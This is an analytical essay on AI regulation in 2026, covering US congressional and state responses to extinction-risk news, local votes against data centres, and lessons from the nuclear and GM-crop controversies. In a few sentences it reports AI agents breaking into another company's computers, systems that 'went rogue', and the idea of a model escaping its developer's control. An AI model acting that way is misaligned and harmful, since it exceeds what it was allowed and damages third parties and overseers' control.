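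President Donald Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His party had campaigned against it as a burden on innovation. Industry's public position also changed. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for regulation in 2023 but told it in May 2025 that none was needed.

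Members of Congress introduced 181 AI-related bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, as Hatz and colleagues note. The only such bill of consequence for AI companies to become law by the end of 2025 was the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, took up the issue after a 14-year-old Texan girl's classmate made fake nude pictures of her.

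The main federal dispute was over pre-emption, which means replacing state laws with federal rules or blocking them without replacing them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and told officials to consider withholding broadband money from states whose AI laws they judged onerous.

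David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defended pre-emption by pointing to 1,200 state bills and 50 states "going in fifty different directions". Hayden objects that most bills fail and few of the enacted ones regulate companies. That answers the point about the number of bills, but even a few conflicting laws could be expensive for a company if they came from states as large as California and New York.

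The December order may have influenced state laws more than news coverage did. It exempted child safety and data centres from the planned federal ban on state AI laws, and states were very active on both in 2026, though Babwah Brennen thinks both subjects would have attracted attention anyway. Only 29 states had passed AI laws by July, down from 39 a year earlier, but the states that held back did not clearly have more broadband money at stake. If California's expected laws are counted, states with AI laws had more to lose on average ($874 million) than states without them ($780 million).

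By July 2026 the US administration had restricted or delayed the release of some of the most advanced AI models on national security grounds, without a new law. The risk of extinction from AI dominated the news two months later.

### The autumn of 2026

Members of Congress reacted almost at once when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought news coverage of extinction risk on 8 September. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a race "to build a death machine first", and even Cruz, who usually stresses competition with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening", Axios reported. Two days later, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week.

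| Days after 8 September | Government response | Immediate legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Newsom signs 13 bills protecting children from technology | New state laws, on present harms |
| 6 | Trump calls the issue a "hoax" | None |
| 10 | Newsom orders agencies to write AI safety rules | State agencies must draft rules |
| 15 | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose banning superintelligence | None |
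| 21 | Report that Senate safety talks have stalled | None |
| 26 | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" | None on companies |
| 69 | California sues OpenAI | Depends on the court |

Most of the proposals in Congress predated the headlines, which brought them more attention but had little to do with their content. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes the main ones. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted to require large developers to publish plans for catastrophic risk, much as California does. Their proposal would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers that included loss of control. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted a "kill switch" in powerful models and federal power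 to order shutdowns.

None of them had enough support to pass. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, a week after the resignation.

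Time was also short. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no time left to act before the November elections. Two weeks later, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) doubted that senators could even introduce a bill by then. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on AI's electricity costs.

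*Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported a September poll that found widespread fear of AI. That fear evidently did not produce agreement on what the law should require, who should enforce it or whether states could go further. Trump's opposition also made it risky for Republicans to support a bill. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

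Trump's position then softened. He met the heads of the largest AI companies and on 4 October announced the "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new* (2026). Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reports that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China.

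Later that month, however, Trump told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The coverage probably made it harder for him to keep dismissing the danger, especially before an election, but it did not persuade him to support strict rules.

California moved faster, and on 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety rules for AI. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 and followed alarm over incidents in which AI systems had gone rogue. Ten days is very quick for a government, and having the 2024 bill to draw on must have helped. The incidents had begun in July, so the September headlines were not the only pressure on him.

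Rivalry with the White House also influenced California's AI policy. When Newsom signed the year's last AI bills on 30 September, he also signed an executive order declaring that California would call artificial intelligence "artificial intelligence". He said in the announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), that super intelligence was clearly not coming from the White House.

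The state laws he signed that month were not a response to the news. California's legislature had to finish its work by 31 August, so it had passed all of them before Coxon resigned. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes limits on children's chatbot sessions. Other laws stop employers from relying only on AI when they dismiss someone and require them to disclose when AI has caused a mass layoff. Another requires companies that sell synthetic genes to check their customers and screen what they send, which could help prevent a biological attack whether or not the attacker uses AI.

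The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit doesn't require new legislation, so it can follow an incident within months. It also concerns damage that has already happened, which a court can assess more easily than a risk of extinction.

California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws on catastrophic AI risk without heavy coverage of existential risk. When heavy coverage came, it did not get a law through Congress before the elections. A federal law could still follow, since two months is a short time for any legislature and the EU took more than three years over its AI Act. But if low coverage had been the main obstacle, a bill that members of both parties already supported should at least have reached a vote.

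### Votes against data centres

Voters had much more effect on data centres, the buildings that house the computers that run AI. On 3 November they voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which cites a count of 41 measures in ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

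State legislators had already responded to such complaints by passing 28 laws on data centres in the first half of 2026. Oklahoma required power companies to charge large users for the costs they create, and Idaho limited which sources data centres could buy cooling water from. For most of the previous 15 years, states had done little about data centres except give them tax breaks.

This is a strong counterexample to the idea that law follows a topic's share of the news. Environmental harm was the least covered of the six risks in the 27-country count. Coverage surely grew after 2024 as more towns fought over particular sites, but people could see that their electricity bills had risen without reading about it in the news.

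Residents who opposed data centres also had a way to act. A town controls its own land and can refuse a building permit, and residents can vote on the matter directly without waiting for a politician to prioritise it. No town can decide how a company in San Francisco trains its next model. Some of the people who voted against a data centre may also have feared human extinction from AI, but the vote was only on the building.

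## How far the nuclear and GMO precedents apply to AI

Writers on AI have drawn four conclusions from the history of nuclear power and GM crops, and the first two contradict each other. Some say that lawmakers neglect existential risk from AI because the news media and the public do. Others say that existential risk is the new scare, and that lawmakers will overreact to it as they did to reactors and GM crops. Scholars who study the public's relationship with science defend the public's risk rankings as value judgments. Some people who want to pause AI development see the European protests against GM crops as a model.

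### A danger that people overlook

People who think existential risk from AI gets too little attention have a better precedent in X-rays and radon than in nuclear reactors, because radiation experts ranked the risks of both much higher than the public did. They argue that a danger with no vivid disaster behind it gets little coverage, so voters don't demand protection and legislators wait to act. A government can't wait until after human extinction to tighten its rules, as it can with a reactor accident.

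The history of the atomic bomb offers another reason not to delay AI safety research. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. Ord concluded that AI developers can't leave their safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because leaked ideas would keep rivals close behind and leave little time for it.

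The main objection is that the evidence is much weaker than it was for X-rays, where experts had estimates of annual deaths. ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023) argues that atomic bombs and viruses have caused real horrors, while many AI risks are "still vague and speculative". But the atomic bomb was also speculative when physicists first warned about it in 1939. Anyone who requires evidence of past harm can never act on a warning about something new. The lack of past harm is therefore a poor reason to ignore the danger, though it does justify doubting any precise estimate of it.

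The argument explains the law less well. The European Union, Britain and three American states all acted on catastrophic AI risk while it was a small part of the news. Thin coverage did not keep existential risk off the political agenda, though the subject may have deserved more coverage.

### A danger that people exaggerate

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who opposed California's SB 1047, fears that exaggerated concerns about AI will deprive people of its benefits, as he believes happened with nuclear power. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says that oil companies worked for years to make people afraid of nuclear energy. He argues that exaggerated safety concerns then held back nuclear power, and that millions of people died early from the air pollution that other energy sources caused.

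The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* extends the comparison to biotechnology, claiming that overstated fears worsened malnutrition in poor countries and killed millions. It also reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to start the debate about existential risk from AI, now worries about causing an overreaction.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* that politicians respond to whichever harm seems most prominent, and that some of the worst American laws date from moments of peak fear. Their examples are the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and the domestic spying that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, told policymakers to hold off on new laws aimed at generative AI until the "hysteria"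 had passed.

This argument is right that excessive caution can kill people, and that hardly anyone notices when it does. The German reactor closures probably caused deaths from air pollution, but nobody can identify the people who died. If caution about AI delayed the discovery of a medicine by ten years, nobody could identify the people who died for lack of it either.

The argument is shaky as history, though. Ng offers no evidence about the oil companies. Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone* says the antinuclear movement "effectively destroyed" American nuclear power, but utilities had stopped ordering reactors largely because demand for electricity had slowed and costs had risen. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also say existential risk gets most of the attention, but in the 27-country news count it appeared in about 7% of the articles that described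 a harm.

In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that human life would end by the close of the century unless a single world government controlled all the major weapons. No such government appeared, and humanity survived. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues use the case only to show that powerful technologies have prompted drastic proposals before. They decline to compare the risk of AI with that of nuclear weapons.

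Survival is weaker evidence against Russell than it seems. If the chance of a nuclear war that ended human life had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through 50 years would have been

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

People would then have survived more often than not, even though the danger was enormous. Russell was wrong to be so certain, but one fortunate outcome can't show that the risk was small.

Supporters of regulation can also reply that the costs of restricting AI are limited. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that rules for one industry have not stopped progress in all the others, and that the possible harms of slowing AI are not worth accepting a substantial risk of extinction to avoid. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of that risk. Suppose a rule delays medical advances and a million people die as a result. Counting only the eight billion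 or so people alive today, the rule saves more lives than it costs, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0125%

Someone who believes the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% could easily expect a good rule to do that, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would see a million deaths with no benefit. The nuclear precedent can't settle this disagreement, because the deaths in Germany resulted from replacing reactors with coal, and economists could compare two power sources with long records.

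### Rankings as value judgments

The scholars Brian Wynne, Sheila Jasanoff and Andy Stirling object to assuming that the public is mistaken when it ranks risks differently from experts. Jasanoff argued in 2003 that governments should ask how experts have framed a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and how people will learn from what happens. Governments cannot answer any of these questions from a table of death rates.

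The focus groups on GM crops, which Wynne helped to run, are some of the best evidence for this view. Marris and colleagues heard much the same arguments in all five countries, although media coverage varied and they had expected the discussions to differ. The arguments also hardly changed between September 1998 and October 1999, although the public debate became much more intense in Britain and France. Participants relied mainly on how institutions had behaved before, along with practical knowledge, such as that bees fly from field to field. These were reasonable grounds for doubt that did not depend on media coverage.

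Official procedures made it hard to raise such doubts. For *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues interviewed people who had helped to regulate GM crops in Britain, where an advisory committee assessed the safety of each crop separately. Its former chair said it was easy to approve one insect-resistant crop, because it would only slightly reduce the insects that birds eat. But the chair said the effect would be "enormous" if every farmer grew such crops, and no one was responsible for assessing the combined effect. The committee could not consider corporate control of food or the lack of consumer choice, so people who cared about those issues had to argue about safety instead.

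AI law could repeat this mistake. EU and California rules for powerful models require each company to examine its own models. Even if every model passes its tests, the models together could put millions of people out of work or concentrate power in a few companies. A voter who says that AI is "dangerous" may be objecting to those outcomes.

*The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* describes Stirling's distinction between risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance, which depends on how much people know about the possible outcomes and their likelihoods. Road accidents are a risk in this sense, because analysts know both. Extinction from AI is an uncertainty at best, because people can describe the outcome but have no agreed way to estimate its likelihood. The public's estimates therefore can't be checked against a correct figure. As *Framing ‘fracking’* explains, Stirling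 thinks that even a possible problem justifies questions from a wide range of people. Such scrutiny need not end in a ban.

Ngaire Woods, dean of Oxford's school of government, argues in a 2026 column in The Manila Times that most people can't assess technical claims about AI, so they judge the institutions in charge of it instead. She notes that people are more excited about AI in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden, where at least half trust the government to do what is right, than in the United States, where 39% do. These countries are too few to establish that trust explains the difference, especially as they differ in many other ways.

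Values cannot settle questions of fact, and whether a company could lose control of an AI model is a question of fact, just as the number of deaths from X-rays was. *Science to the rescue or contingent progress*, a comparison of British discussions of new technologies, found that experts tended to treat social and ethical issues as separate from the technology. This can hide value judgments, although failing to separate them can also hide factual errors.

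The defence of lay values also gives little support for ranking extinction low. Extinction is the extreme case of both catastrophic potential and harm to future generations, which Slovic and his colleagues wanted experts to take into account. If people rank it below lost jobs, they probably think it unlikely or believe they can do nothing about it, and new evidence could change either belief.

### GM protest as a model

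The GM case appeals to people who want to pause AI development because campaigners won without a GM disaster. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, though unrelated to GM crops, helped turn the public against them. The campaigners defeated large companies and had allies in government at key moments. An AI protest movement might likewise succeed without any deaths caused by AI.

The GM campaigners' most effective method, the consumer boycott, does not transfer well to AI. British supermarkets could drop GM soya cheaply, but AI companies sell to many kinds of business, and a firm that relies on an AI model to write its software would immediately notice losing it. Investors have also been willing to fund AI companies through years of losses, which makes a boycott less threatening. The GM moratorium relied on a voting rule that let five governments block the rest, but the leading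 AI companies are mostly American, and no group of countries can veto their work.

AI risks are also harder to contain within a region than those of GM food. European restrictions let Europeans avoid GM food even if American farmers plant nothing else, but European restrictions on AI would not protect them from a model that escaped its developer's control in California. A pause would have to cover every country able to build such a model, whereas GM protesters neither achieved nor needed worldwide restrictions.

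American votes against data centres are a much closer match to the nuclear and GMO precedents, because towns can refuse a site. Enough local refusals could slow AI by making computing power scarcer and more expensive, although companies can often build elsewhere.

### Five points of comparison

The next table compares the three cases on the points that matter most to these arguments.

| | Nuclear power | GM crops | AI |
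|---|---|---|---|
| Who ranks the risk higher | The public | The public | The public, compared with most AI researchers; some risk specialists and developers are more worried |
| How far experts agree | Mostly agree that reactors are safe; dispute the odds of a major accident | Strong agreement on food safety; less on farming | Deep disagreement about existential risk |
| Main evidence | Counted deaths, plus models of rare accidents | Safety tests, field trials and health records | Reported cases of present harms; forecasts of extinction |
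| What experts and companies gain | Mostly gain from reassurance | Mostly gain from reassurance | Can gain from either reassurance or warnings |
| Whether people can reverse errors | They can close a reactor, but not quickly clean up fallout | Farmers can stop planting, but resistant weeds remain | Companies can withdraw a service, but not a model that others have copied; extinction is permanent |

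One survey found the public more worried about AI than the experts, as in the nuclear and GM controversies. This is surprising because the usual complaint is that the public neglects what AI experts fear. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and 118 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences about 18 risks. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and also thought existential risks more likely. They were also more likely than the researchers to want AI development to slow down.

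The researchers in this survey may not have been typical, since the team emailed 8,000 of them and fewer than 2% took part. But the two groups broadly agreed on the order of risks, and both considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, such as the loss of privacy, but much more damaging if they happened. The claim that the public overlooks what "experts" fear is therefore accurate only for some experts, mainly specialists in catastrophic risk and some developers.

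Disagreement among experts weakens the two opposing arguments about AI equally. Supporters of GM food could point to national academies that had reviewed hundreds of studies. On existential risk from AI, both sides can name distinguished scientists, so advice to follow the experts does not help a legislator decide. Signing an open letter also does not always mean agreeing with everything in it. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite interviews with early signatories of the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, most of whom did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Many were more concerned about existing problems.

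In the nuclear and GMO controversies, suspicion about motives fell mostly on those who said the technology was safe, because the companies saying so were selling the reactors and seeds. In the AI controversy, it also falls on those who warn of danger. Ng accuses large AI companies of calling the technology dangerous in order to block free open-source competitors. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may have reasons to play down risks that their own work creates. Ng's businesses depend on AI, while campaigners against existential risk depend on donors who fear that risk. These motives are reasons to check the claims, but they do not show that the claims are false.

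The best argument for treating AI more cautiously than GM crops is that AI failures may be harder to reverse. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls the worst AI failures "one-way doors" and notes that models spread cheaply once a company has released their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Building a nuclear weapon requires rare materials that inspectors can look for, but anyone with suitable computers can run a copied model, and its developer cannot recall every copy.

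Excessive regulation is easier to undo than a catastrophe, but undoing it is still difficult. The EU took more than two decades to relax its GM rules for gene-edited plants, and Germany can't restart the reactors it has demolished. Almost any imagined catastrophe would be permanent, so irreversibility justifies extra caution only when people have some reason to think the catastrophe could happen.

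### Experts who warn and experts who reassure

Experts in both the nuclear and GM fields began by warning of risks, though most went on to reassure a worried public. Some of the people building AI are likewise warning about it, saying it could kill everyone, while others dismiss the idea.

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing their findings on nuclear fission because he feared others would use them to build a bomb. In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and several colleagues called for a voluntary halt to certain genetic engineering experiments. They worried that harmless bacteria might acquire cancer-causing genes, or that dangerous ones might become resistant to antibiotics. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the biologists' efforts to police themselves, including the Asilomar conference of 1975,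 as a small part of a much larger process.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, then held its own public hearings. A local board met twice a week through the autumn of 1976, and in February 1977 the city adopted rules stricter than the federal ones.

Within a few years, many biologists had gone from warning the public to reassuring it. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how leading German molecular biologists tried to calm the public in the late 1970s and early 1980s, many of them by arguing that combining genes in a laboratory only sped up what happens in nature. Experience probably explains part of this change, since the feared accidents had not happened. Money may explain another part. Peter Hans Hofschneider, one of the best-known German experts, had co-founded the biotechnology company Biogen in 1978.

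AI researchers may be at a similar early stage, in which case more of them will offer reassurance if nothing terrible happens. But early warnings have a mixed record, since Szilard's fear came true within six years and the biologists' worst fears have not in more than fifty. The comparison with 1974 is also imperfect because genetic engineering was then confined to laboratories, but companies already sell AI to the public while warning about its risks.

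Cambridge is also a counterexample to the claim that public scrutiny kills innovation. After adopting its rules, the city became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted the industry anyway, but the rules evidently did not drive it away.

### Why a dreaded danger got little coverage

Research on dread suggests that people would be very afraid of extinction from AI. It would be catastrophic, involuntary, uncontrollable and new, much like the reactor accident that League members and students imagined in the 1970s. Many people say they are concerned when a pollster raises the subject, but few think of it unprompted or treat it as a political priority. Ng mentions a large study by a British group in which warnings about extinction largely failed to alarm people, while messages about AI in warfare, the environment, job losses and harm to children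 worked better.

These findings are compatible with the theory, which describes how people react to a hazard when they think about it but doesn't predict how often they will think about it. Most people also encounter AI as a chatbot that they chose to use and can close, so the product they use has few of the qualities that make people dread a hazard.

Dread can't explain the low coverage before September 2026 either. If anything, it makes that coverage more puzzling, because frightening stories attract readers. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote an editor at *The Guardian* who said that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as one on the best cases. That is only one pair of articles, but it suggests that the low coverage was not due to a lack of interest among readers.

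A lack of events to report is a better explanation. Even an event does not always attract coverage. The press hardly noticed the Fermi meltdown of 1966, which happened before frightening accounts of nuclear power were common. Frightening accounts of AI appeared long before any such event. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* traces them to the films about uncontrolled science that followed the atomic bombings of 1945, such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *Godzilla*.

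The open letters of 2023 gave reporters something to cover for a few weeks. They had much more to cover in 2026, when AI agents broke into another company's computers and an employee then resigned in protest. This timing fits well with the explanation that reporters had earlier lacked events to cover, but it doesn't rule out others. Editors may also have doubted the danger or had too much other AI news to print.

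### The limits of a single precedent

Historians and other scholars warn against drawing firm lessons from one case. Hatz notes that a single case can't establish a general rule, and that history can't show what would have happened under different decisions. Most of the works Hatz reviews compare AI with nuclear weapons and the treaties that control them, which are a poor guide to public attitudes towards power stations. Hatz still finds the comparison useful for generating ideas and for showing which policies probably won't work for AI. Inspectors can track uranium, for example, much more easily than software.

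Writers can also choose from many other precedents. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* surveys 55 analogies for AI and warns lawmakers against using them without thought. Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI* argues that AI resembles slowly developing technologies such as telephones and vaccines more than nuclear weapons. Someone who starts from telephones will see less need for emergency laws than someone who starts from nuclear weapons.

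An article in Issues in Science and Technology recommends comparing several cases, and its third, after nuclear secrecy and genetic engineering, is the polygraph. An American court rejected polygraph evidence in the early 1920s, but by 1983 employers and others outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year. The article compares this with facial recognition, which police and businesses adopted before anyone had properly regulated it. The polygraph is a better precedent than a nuclear reactor for many of AI's present harms, because the danger came from people trusting an unreliable product too much.

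Choosing famous controversies as precedents also makes a similar one over AI seem more likely than it is. People remember nuclear power and GM crops because the public turned against them, and rarely cite the technologies that caused similar worries and then became ordinary. In the 2000s, for example, many people asked whether nanotechnology, which works with materials at the scale of molecules, would be "the next GM", and one campaign group demanded a moratorium. Kearnes and colleagues thought a direct comparison probably had limited value because the two technologies were very different. No public revolt on the scale of the GM controversy followed.
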